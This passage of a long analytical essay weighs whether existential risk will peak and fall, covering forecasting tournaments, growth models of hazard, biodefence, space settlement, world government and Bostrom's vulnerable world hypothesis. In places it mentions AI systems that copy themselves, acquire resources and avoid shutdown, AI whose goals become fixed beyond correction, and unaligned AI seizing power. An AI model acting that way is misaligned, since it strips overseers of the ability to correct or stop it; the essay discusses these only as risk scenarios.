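### Do errors about AI discredit forecasts of extinction?

The errors matter because timing was one of the two main disagreements in the tournament. Teams that gave low estimates often argued that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive by 2100, that progress might need new breakthroughs, and that past predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Events since 2022 have weakened this part of their case considerably.

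The other main subject was how an AI system could kill everyone, and test scores in mathematics provide little evidence about that. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought very capable AI almost certain by 2100, but their estimates of the probability that it would cause an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each group expected to learn from various events before 2030. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing about existential risk from whether AI solved new mathematical problems, so a sceptic who keeps the same estimate after the events of 2026 is consistent.

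However, consistency is a weak defence of a figure as low as 0.12%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they applied this assumption to robots, deployment and government responses as well as to AI itself. It failed for AI research, which gives them some reason to trust it less elsewhere. If a sceptic now gives a 10% chance that the concerned group's whole outlook is right, their estimate should be about 2%, because a tenth of that group's 20% is 2% and the sceptic's original figure adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

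The tournament results don't vindicate the concerned group either, because people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. Fast progress is also ambiguous evidence about danger. Of the 22 participants in the collaboration, ten thought a year of economic growth above 15% by 2070 would mean a higher risk from AI, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful systems, and others as a sign that people had learned to control them.

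The errors cast more doubt on the timing of the forecast risk than on its total. The sceptics placed much of their risk after 2100 because they expected AI to take centuries to gain power. If it takes decades, part of the 12% they assigned to the 22nd century belongs in the 21st, and their peak moves closer to the early one the concerned group expects. Whether the risk would then fall depends on what happens after AI becomes powerful, which none of the resolved questions covered.

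The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The answers may provide more evidence about who understands AI, but they will probably not end the dispute over extinction. Of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues examined, the most useful for bringing the two sides together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

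## Economic models in which risk rises and then falls

Forecasts can show when people expect risk to fall, but not why it would fall. One reason economists have proposed is that people become willing to give up more for safety as they grow richer. Aschenbrenner (2020) built this idea into a model of economic growth in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell.

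The idea that risk rises and then falls comes from environmental economics. On the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. On an existential risk Kuznets curve, risk likewise rises as technology advances, then falls once society is rich enough to pay for safety.

### Consumption, safety and the hazard rate

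Aschenbrenner's model has two sectors. One produces consumption goods, *C*. The other produces safety goods, *H*, which include pollution control, nuclear treaties and equipment that keeps dangerous germs inside laboratories. Each sector employs workers, who make the goods, and scientists, whose ideas raise the workers' output. The hazard rate at any time is

δ·C^ε·H^(−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the hazard, ε measures how strongly consumption raises it, and β measures how strongly safety goods reduce it. Suppose ε is 1 and β is 0.8. If consumption and the production of safety goods both double, the hazard rises by about 15%. Keeping the hazard unchanged while consumption doubles requires about 2.4 times as many safety goods.

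Dangers such as climate change depend on total emissions, so *C* and *H* are totals rather than amounts per person, and the size of the economy matters. In his 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner first assumes that the shares of workers and scientists in each sector never change. The hazard then falls towards zero if ε is less than β, stays constant if they are equal, and grows without limit if ε is greater.

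### Why richer people buy more safety

The shares do change if people choose them sensibly, because each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before. A parameter γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

Suppose γ is 1.5, and measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. Doubling consumption raises wellbeing by 29% for someone who consumes 4 units a year, but by only 3% for someone who consumes 100. The richer person also has much more to lose by dying, because a year of life is worth 18 years of their own consumption, compared with 2 for the poorer person.

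A planner who weighs these values spends little on safety while people are poor, so the hazard rises with consumption. As people grow richer, the planner moves workers and scientists into the safety sector. The share left in the consumption sector can keep shrinking forever while consumption keeps growing, because better ideas raise output per worker fast enough. The planner makes this shift even without special concern for distant generations, because the value of life rises relative to consumption at any discount rate.

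The hazard falls whenever β times the growth rate of safety goods exceeds ε times the growth rate of consumption. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep its total over time finite. When ε equals β and the shares are fixed, the hazard never changes, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But if the planner chooses the best allocation and γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, at γ − 1 times the growth rate of consumption per person. For example, if γ is 1.5 and consumption per person grows by 1% a year, the hazard falls by 0.5% a year.

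If ε is moderately greater than β, the hazard may rise and then fall. If ε is much greater and new ideas quickly become harder to find, no allocation prevents an eventual catastrophe.

The 2019 draft treats every catastrophe as reducing human welfare to about zero and explicitly leaves out a lasting spread of global authoritarianism, so it doesn't cover all existential risk. Thorstad points out that risk in the 2020 model may keep rising for several centuries before falling.

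### When the hazard depends on technology

In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop the two sectors and begin with a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, *A*. They then change the variable over which they add it up:

∫ δ(A_t) dt = ∫ δ(A) · (dA/dt)^(−1) dA

The left integral adds up the hazard year by year, while the right one adds it up over levels of technology, multiplying the hazard at each level by the time society spends there. Faster growth means a larger dA/dt, so society spends less time at each level. If a dangerous range of technology carries a hazard of 0.2% a year, crossing it in 100 years adds 0.2 to the total hazard, while crossing it in 50 adds 0.1.

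Faster growth can therefore raise the risk in the next few years and still lower the total risk over all time. If the total is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference to whether an existential catastrophe eventually happens.

The result does not carry over to a fixed period such as the next two centuries. If the most dangerous range lies 250 years away at the present pace, doubling the pace brings it to 125 years away and halves the time spent in it. This lowers the total risk but raises the risk over the next two centuries.

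Nothing in this first model makes later technology safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who chooses *x*, the share of potential consumption that society keeps. The rest pays for safety, either directly, as with pandemic detection, or through bans on risky ways of producing things. Consumption is *A* times *x*, and the hazard is

δ̄·A^α·x^β

Long survival now depends on two conditions. The first is that β exceeds α, so society can lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. The second is that γ exceeds 1. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is too slow for long survival, and if γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economists whose estimates support a γ above 1.

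### The simulated curve over two centuries

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate one such curve, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, and the hazard in 2024 is about 0.1% a year. In this simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe from 2024 onwards. Their equations and parameters imply the following path.

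| Year | Hazard per year | Share of potential consumption that people give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.11% | None |
| 2049 | 0.18% | None |
| 2124 | 0.12% | 61% |
| 2224 | 0.08% | 88% |

In this model, the hazard peaks around 2049 and does not return to its 2024 level until about 2150. The cumulative risk over the two centuries from 2024 is about 22%. Holding the hazard constant at its 2024 rate gives 19%, which is close but slightly too low, even though the model is designed to produce a peak.

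The decline is slow because, in the long run, the hazard falls at a fifth of the growth rate of technology. At 2% growth, the hazard takes over 170 years to halve. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, the hazard would halve every 17 years once it was falling, though it would have risen much faster beforehand. A one-off jump of ten years' progress in 2024 would raise the chance of surviving for ever by only about 0.7 percentage points.

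### When experiments are dangerous

These results assume state risk. If the danger comes from developing new technology, moving faster doesn't necessarily help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by multiplying the hazard by the speed of development raised to the power ζ.

Without any safety policy, the effect of speed on total risk depends on whether ζ is above or below 1. If ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same danger however many others are under way, so doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk, halves the time exposed to it and leaves the total unchanged. The economist Charles Jones assumes ζ is 1 in a model he compares to Russian roulette. Doubling the speed doubles the total risk if ζ is 2 and cuts it by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

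A planner who already spends on safety will spend more when development speeds up. A brief acceleration then lowers the total hazard as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the model exaggerates the benefit of running experiments at the same time, because it assumes that one safety measure protects against all of them. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

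Stopping experiments for ever would be the safest course if they were the only source of risk, but if existing technology poses any state risk, stopping leaves that risk in place indefinitely. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which "may easily be high".

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, concludes from the revision that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. But it quotes a more cautious passage from the paper, according to which the safest growth rate may be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Growth could then be too fast as well as too slow.

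The case against stagnation also concerns the very long run. In the 2024 simulation, the risk over the first two centuries is 19% if technology is frozen at its 2024 level and 22% if growth continues. Freezing technology remains safer until almost 2300.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider changes that speed up or slow down all technology equally. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that slows down only one kind of work. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken. In Gan's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and doing the safety research first can cut this to 8%. The result holds only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the hazard.

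### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad considers the 2020 model one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts that it supports as large a fall in risk as the hypothesis requires. His objections predate the newer version, which addresses some of them better than others.

He argues that most people who think existential risk is high are worried about rogue AI and engineered pathogens, and that these dangers grow with technology, not with consumption. The 2020 formula's results might not hold if technology replaced consumption in it, because technology is an input to production in both sectors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which the hazard depends on technology, withstands this criticism.

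Formally it does, but much of the worry remains. Since *x* equals *C*/*A*, the hazard in the newer model can also be written as δ̄·A^(α−β)·C^β. If β is greater than α, better technology makes the world safer at any fixed level of consumption. The model thus assumes that society can always control a new danger by consuming less than it could. That seems reasonable for pandemics, since money buys surveillance and vaccines. It is much less obvious for a pathogen that one small group could build no matter how little everyone else consumed. If α is at least as large as β for such dangers, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

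Thorstad also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. Full protection from asteroids would require a way to deflect them, but mining companies or armies might use the same technology, and they would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. The newer model can represent such cases because each level of technology includes both harmful and protective inventions.

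It still assumes that enough sacrifice can push the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. But even if no amount of spending could remove a hazard of 0.01% a year, that hazard would add up to only about 2% over two centuries.

His objection about politics matters much more for the next two centuries. The planner acts for everyone, whereas a country that pays for safety, a global public good, receives only part of the benefit, so each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. Voters and officials also neglect the distant future for reasons that a discount rate doesn't capture, such as short election cycles.

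The 2024 simulation gives some idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the world consists of five equal countries, each counts only the benefit to its own people, and the hazard depends on the average of their efforts. None of them would start making sacrifices until just after 2100, when the hazard would have reached about 0.5% a year. The cumulative risk over the two centuries from 2024 would be about 50% instead of 22%, and humanity's chance of surviving for ever would fall from 65% to about 25%.

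The hazard still peaks and declines in this example, so selfish governments delay the Kuznets curve but do not prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their conclusions about growth. They argue that slowing technology reduces total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the extra safety that wealth would eventually bring.

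### Models in which risk does not fall

*The Economics of p(doom)* describes how such a failure could become permanent. In its AI-run economy, the AI's goals become fixed before anyone discovers that growth is making extinction more likely, so nothing is ever spent on safety. The side effects of growth might include pollution, new weapons or the loss of any meaningful role for people. According to the paper, risk would be expected to follow a Kuznets curve instead if people could still correct the AI's goals.

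When the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, extinction is eventually certain. If the constant of proportionality is *k*, consumption grows at rate *g* and the hazard starts at zero, humanity's expected lifespan after the AI takes over is √(π/(2*kg*)) years. With *k* at 0.0001, humanity would last about 560 years on average at 5% growth and about 229 years at 30% growth. Faster growth shortens the expected lifespan because wealth adds to the danger and nobody uses it to buy protection.

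With 30% growth, the risk is 0.15% in the first decade but 45% over two centuries. Extending the first decade's rate over that whole period would give about 3%.

In the bounded variant, where the hazard levels off at a ceiling, extinction is still certain eventually but may take a very long time. With a ceiling of 0.1% a year, the risk over two centuries would be at most 18%.

With a discount rate of 3% and a γ of 1.5, a planner in the paper's model would accept an existential risk of at most about 0.009% a year in exchange for 30% growth. At that level of risk, humanity would last more than 11,000 years on average, and the total risk over the next two centuries would be less than 2%.

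These cases differ from the Kuznets models mainly in whether anyone is able and willing to spend on safety, rather than in how dangerous growth is. Wealth lowers risk only if whoever controls it values human survival and can still change course.

### Dating the peak

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy defines a time of perils that begins when a new technological regime arrives. He calculates its yearly risk from the forecasts in the 2022 tournament instead of deriving it from people's preferences. A later start gives a higher yearly risk, because the same forecast for 2100 is spread over fewer years. For example, the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 works out at about 0.00017% a year if the period begins in 2040, and 0.0005% if it begins in 2080.

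A rate derived in this way may fairly summarize what forecasters believe about this century, but it doesn't show when the dangerous period would end, because their forecasts stop at 2100. Clancy relies on the same growth models for the idea that risk might later fall. He thinks these models fit the evidence that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer.

The growth models show that a temporary peak in risk is a coherent possibility, even if people don't become wiser or more concerned about distant generations. Such a peak requires the value of extra consumption to decline fast enough, safety spending to work well enough, and someone to choose that spending with everyone's survival in mind.

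These models can't show that the peak is near, because they assume its date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their parameters partly so that the hazard would begin to fall about a century after 1949, which made the curve easier to see. With a less dangerous technology or a lower value of life, the same equations would give a peak centuries later.

The model also fits badly with the highest estimates of present danger. If the hazard without any safety effort had been about 10% per decade in 2024, instead of 1%, and the simulation's other parameters were the same, the planner would already have been giving up nearly 40% of potential consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the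 cost of regulation, as well as spending that also serves other purposes. But those omissions could hardly amount to 40% of consumption. Anyone who accepts both the 10% estimate and the rest of the simulation must therefore conclude that governments are very far from the policy that makes the hazard fall.

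## Arguments that technology, space settlement or world government will lower risk

Risk might fall even if governments never spend as much on safety as the growth models recommend. In September 2022 Carl Shulman gave seven reasons on the EA Forum to expect this within a few centuries. Two depend on advanced AI. The other five are wealth and technology that protect people from natural disasters, cheap ways to detect and block pathogens, the means to survive a nuclear winter, local production that recovers quickly from disruption, and settlements in space. Shulman thinks that once this safe condition is reached, the risk would be about one in a million per century.

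Ord's figures imply a total existential risk of about 18% this century. If natural disasters and nuclear war could no longer end humanity, that total would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Perfect protection against engineered pandemics as well would lower it to about 15%, most of it from AI. Excluding AI risk, the same improvements would lower the total from about 9% to 5%, and nearly all of that 5% comes from Ord's "other" and "unforeseen" dangers of human origin.

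### Defences against pathogens, famine and collapse

Ordinary biodefence prepares for known diseases one at a time. *The four pillars*, a plan that resembles Shulman's earlier proposals, argues that this can't stop a determined attacker, who can alter a germ or pick one that defenders haven't prepared for. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, tried to engineer a strain of plague resistant to more than 15 kinds of antibiotic. The plan relies instead on the fact that any catastrophic pathogen has to get into human bodies and spread widely.

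To catch a new pathogen early, laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in samples of sewage or air, so they could also find germs nobody was looking for. The plan's target is to detect any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it by the time about one person in a thousand has caught it.

Essential workers would wear reusable respirators that cost less than $50 and let through at most 1% of particles. If everyone wears one that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, about one particle in 10,000 passes from one person to another. The plan estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million of them by the end of 2027 for under $500 million. Everyone else would stay indoors, in buildings with better air filters, ultraviolet lamps or a disinfecting vapour.

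Most of this needs no scientific breakthrough, but little of it is in place. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a national sequencing network. According to *The Shield and The Spear*, an article from the American military's media service, DVIDS, military operators are still evaluating field sequencing in exercises. Shulman expects many countries to have enough sequencing capacity by 2050. If engineered pathogens posed a risk of 0.05% a year, the cumulative risk over two centuries would be 9.5%, but only about 1.2% if defences ended the danger in 2050.

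The hardest case in the plan is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They might infect people, animals and plants, persist in soil and dust, and spread worldwide within months. A respirator would then have to protect against a contaminated environment instead of another person's breath, so the figure of one in 10,000 would no longer apply. Finland and Switzerland have shelters that can withstand a biological attack and hold all their citizens, about 0.2% of the world's population, but only until the food runs out.

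Whether the protection lasts depends on upkeep as well as technology. According to the plan, detection should favour the defender in the long run, since recognising a dangerous organism is easier than designing one, but only if somebody keeps paying for it. Respirators can last a little over ten years in storage, so a country might have to replace its stockpile 15 or 20 times in two centuries, perhaps without ever using it. Ord found that spending in Britain and America was low even soon after Covid, which is a bad sign. Shulman answers that people will buy more protection as the threat grows, which seems right for a threat that gives some warning.

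His narrower claim about nuclear winter is that advanced technology will protect neutral countries from its effects, presumably by letting them grow food without much sunlight. That would save a great many lives, but it wouldn't make war less likely. It would also add little to humanity's chance of survival if some people would almost certainly survive even a full nuclear war without it.

Short supply chains would also reduce the risk that survivors of a collapse never recover. If a town could make tools, medicines and machine parts from stored designs, it could rebuild without waiting for a factory on another continent. But the same equipment might also let one person make weapons.

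### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought the underlying problem was that people had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Ord, who quotes him, treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy, and hopes it will mature by acquiring what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience and compassion. A group can have qualities that its members lack. A pension fund can plan for 2080 even if most of its members rarely think past next year. Humanity might likewise become more patient without any change in the average person.

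Thorstad replies that neither man explains what this wisdom consists of, why it should grow so much, or how it would cut risk many times over. He accepts that institutions can make a country more patient. Some countries have set up citizens' assemblies or appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and this has led to more effort on climate change. But he thinks voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

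Nuclear weapons are one test of whether people grow wiser about a danger they understand, and the result is mixed. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945. Yet, as Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that annihilation was possible. Disarming would have removed much of the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

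Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in a March 2022 working paper, but in the published version he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. The weaker conclusion is better for the argument from wisdom, because without a mechanism nobody should count on risk falling, but it still might.

### Settling other worlds

Sagan also argued for space settlement. He wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", because a single disaster can kill a species that lives on a single planet. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in 2019 that settling space is humanity's only realistic chance of surviving in the long run. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), a later defence of settlement, he argues that some of the opposition comes from a wider reaction against the Enlightenment.

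The argument that space settlement lowers risk depends on disasters striking different worlds independently. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. If there were also a 5% chance of a disaster that destroyed every settlement, the chance of losing them all would be at least 5%, however many there were.

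Thorstad agrees that space settlement would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and the dangers that account for most of it could spread between planets. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth, or that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to carry it to another planet. Settlements around distant stars might have years to prepare for such threats, but nobody will live there for many millennia.

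Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that only some of the settlements have to survive. Distance makes war difficult and removes many of the reasons for it. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other because they hardly interact at all. Ord had argued that unaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one, but Rendall points out that a dangerous message does harm only if someone receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off all contact. A few groups might even lose modern technology and survive for a long time in Neolithic conditions.

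Commenters on Rendall's post reasonably objected that a hostile AI could send a killer probe instead of a message, and that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to go after hermits in the outer solar system. One commenter answered that it would need equally strange ones to kill isolated islanders on Earth, so anyone who expects AI to cause extinction here already assumes that it would kill isolated people.

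Another commenter pointed out that people on other worlds would need at least today's technology to stay alive. This rules out Rendall's Neolithic survivors anywhere but Earth, the only place in the solar system with breathable air.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks settling space would increase the risk. According to a critical review in The Space Review, his book *Dark Skies* puts space settlement in the same category of threat as nuclear war and recommends never attempting it, or at least waiting several centuries. In a passage that Rendall quotes, Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that a bomb is less of a threat if it takes years to arrive, because the target has time to prepare.

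A commenter also worried that each new settlement is another place where someone might invent a weapon that could destroy all the others, such as machines that copy themselves and spread from planet to planet. If such weapons are possible, adding settlements increases the risk.

Over the next two centuries, these disputes may matter less than how long settlement takes. *Space Case* (2025), a sceptical exchange about humanity's future in space, observes that even living ten metres below the ocean's surface, which would be vastly easier than living in space, is essentially beyond people's means. Lankhof is more hopeful in *Security Among The Stars*, and thinks settlement could greatly increase humanity's security at a manageable cost if people go about it the right way.

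One of Rendall's readers suggested that a colony needn't be fully self-sufficient, as long as its people could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter and then return to Earth. Such a colony is easier to imagine by 2200 than a self-sufficient one. But a sealed refuge in Antarctica or under the sea could serve the same purpose, probably much sooner and for far less money.

### World government

Jebari and Adler use theories of international relations to explain how risk could fall. They expect a "world system of governance" to emerge eventually, meaning global institutions with enough authority to settle disputes between countries and make war between them much less likely. This might be a single world state or a union of sovereign countries, like a larger European Union.

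The first way a world government would lower extinction risk is by preventing wars between great powers. Jebari and Adler think smaller nuclear wars, such as one between India and Pakistan, are unlikely to produce a nuclear winter severe enough to cause human extinction.

A world government would also end the rivalry that makes great powers careless in peacetime. The Soviet Union could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 its bioweapons programme accidentally released anthrax. An AI race could encourage similar neglect of safety.

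Finally, countries would find it easier to cooperate under a world authority. During the Covid pandemic they hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. A world authority could penalise countries that leave the cost of safety to others, and it could free up some of the money spent on armed forces, which came to $2.4 trillion worldwide in 2023. Jebari and Adler consider it difficult to predict how much all this would reduce the risk, and they don't give an estimate.

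Thorstad had already considered unity, one of Ord's civilisational virtues, and found its effect too small. A government that cares only about its own citizens, and governs 5% of the world's population, counts only a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe. A world government would count all of it and so have 20 times as strong a reason to prevent the catastrophe. For China, with about 17% of the world's people, the factor is only about six. Thorstad admits that a twentyfold increase is considerable, but his argument about the value of the far future requires a fall in risk orders of magnitude larger.

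Jebari and Adler answer that the main benefit comes from ending rivalry, not from stronger concern for humanity. Two rivals who both want to survive may still build dangerous weapons because each fears the other will build them first. A system that ended the rivalry would remove that motive even if neither side came to care more about foreigners. This is a good reply, and a twentyfold change also helps much more over two centuries than over a billion years. If the hazard itself fell by that factor, from 10% to 0.5% per decade, the cumulative risk over two centuries would drop from 88% to just under 10%. But a government with 20 times the incentive might achieve a smaller reduction.

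It is much less certain that such a system will ever exist. Jebari and Adler draw on several schools of thought that expect one for different reasons. Realists hold that states care above all about their own security, and after Hiroshima some concluded that no state could protect itself alone. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire. Deudney prefers to require several separate authorities to agree before anyone can use such weapons, so that no single government controls them all.

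According to Alexander Wendt, people and nations want others to recognize them as equals, and will struggle for that recognition until they get it, sometimes at the cost of their own safety. He argues that only a world state can guarantee it to everyone, and guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years. Liberal theorists expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to tie countries together until war between them is practically impossible. As evidence of this trend, Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022.

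The realist John Mearsheimer does not expect a world government. In his view, states with no authority above them must compete for power to survive, and strong states use international institutions as tools. He also thinks the oceans make it too hard for any one state to dominate the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, drones and cyberwarfare have made oceans less of a barrier, but they leave liberal theorists to answer his first objection. That objection is more serious, because a peaceful union requires states to give up some of their power before they can be sure their rivals will too.

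The timing is also doubtful. Jebari and Adler extend fifty years of growth in trade and treaties across several centuries, which is as risky as extending a ten-year estimate of extinction risk. If Wendt guessed correctly in 2003, a world state might not arrive until about 2200, and humanity would have to survive most of the next two centuries without it. An attempt to unite the world by force could make those centuries more dangerous.

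Once established, the system would have to last. Deudney thinks his version would be stable at least as long as the Earth is the only geopolitical actor. An independent Mars would end that condition, so space settlement could undermine world governance as a source of safety. Jebari and Adler say their argument makes it more likely that people can survive the following centuries and perhaps millennia, but they don't promise safety for a billion years.

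### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Jebari and Adler assume that terrorists and small wars are unlikely to threaten the whole species. Bostrom describes how a new invention could make that assumption false. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes, so if the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually find it.

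In his main example, he changes one fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. He supposes instead that it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

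According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

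Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. This threshold is far short of an existential catastrophe, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if humanity would survive every technology that caused such devastation.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

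| Vulnerability | How devastation comes about | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | A few people want it, and anyone can do it | A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Nuclear submarines that an enemy can easily track and destroy | A global authority that bans the weapons and inspects every state |
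| Many small harms | Vast numbers of people each do slight damage | Global warming of 15–20°C | Global rules, with penalties for polluters |
| Hidden danger | People go ahead because they have misjudged the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

A hidden danger is less far-fetched than the physics example makes it sound. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted an explosion of about six megatons. It reached 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The first atomic test, nine years earlier, had raised the more serious question of whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and scientists correctly calculated that it would not.

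Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The record of past inventions gives a very rough guide to the risk. If every invention has the same unknown chance of being a black ball, Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 50% chance of drawing at least one during a period that brings as many inventions as all of history so far. For a period with a tenth as many, the chance is about 9%. The starting assumption that every share of black balls, from none to all, is equally likely is pessimistic. However, the figures may be too low because the calculation gives an engineered virus the same chance of being a black ball as a stone axe.

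The hypothesis doesn't imply that risk will stay high forever. Affordable protection can remove a vulnerability, and a change in governance could prevent disaster even if the vulnerability remains. But Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) includes a scenario in which humanity survives one time of perils and later faces a second great danger. In that case, risk could peak more than once over the next two centuries, and people could easily mistake a long quiet period between peaks for lasting safety.

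Bostrom doubts that better values would offer much protection if mass destruction became easy. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause disaster with a new weapon. Halving their number may not help at all if one person is enough. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving would prevent disaster in only about one case in twenty.

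He is more favourable to differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could gain time, but it isn't a complete solution if destruction remains easier than defence however far technology advances. Shulman argues plausibly that defenders can win against pathogens. That doesn't show they can win against weapons nobody has thought of, and Ord considered unforeseen dangers of human origin as great a risk as engineered pandemics.

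Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect against most kinds of black ball. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, while AI software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output, at $140 per person a year. The world governance Jebari and Adler expect would not be enough against easy mass destruction unless it also made every country monitor its population this closely.

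Such a system could itself be disastrous. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If that regime lasted, it would be a lock-in, and possibly the "world in chains" that Ord fears. Bostrom does not judge overall whether the protection would be worth the danger.

Waiting for a clear threat before deciding is also risky. A surveillance system on this scale would take years to build, but if someone published a simple way to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, governments might have only days or hours to respond. Bostrom suggests that they could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

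## Whether advanced AI would end the dangerous period

Most routes to safety described so far are slow. Wendt's world state might not exist until 2200, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation the yearly hazard stays above its 2024 level until about 2150. People who expect the danger to pass within a few decades are therefore mostly relying on AI to end it. AI is also the largest single risk in Ord's estimates, and the danger from it might come only once.

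Thorstad's published paper, *High risk, low reward*, leaves this argument out except for a footnote, which mentions that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. The footnote credits the idea to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and adds that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in the space of a paper. When readers of the earlier forum version brought up AI, Thorstad said he was happy for them to read him as leaving the matter open. His objections to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement therefore don't apply to the version of the time of perils hypothesis that is probably most common among people who worry about AI.

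### From aligned AI to lasting safety

The argument assumes that companies or governments will build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The first such systems might pursue goals nobody intended and take power. But if the builders align these systems, the builders will have an enormous and very capable workforce. This workforce could stop anyone from building hostile AI, develop vaccines and look for secret weapons programmes. Governments could also use it to enforce agreements that never lapse, which would keep the hazard close to zero.

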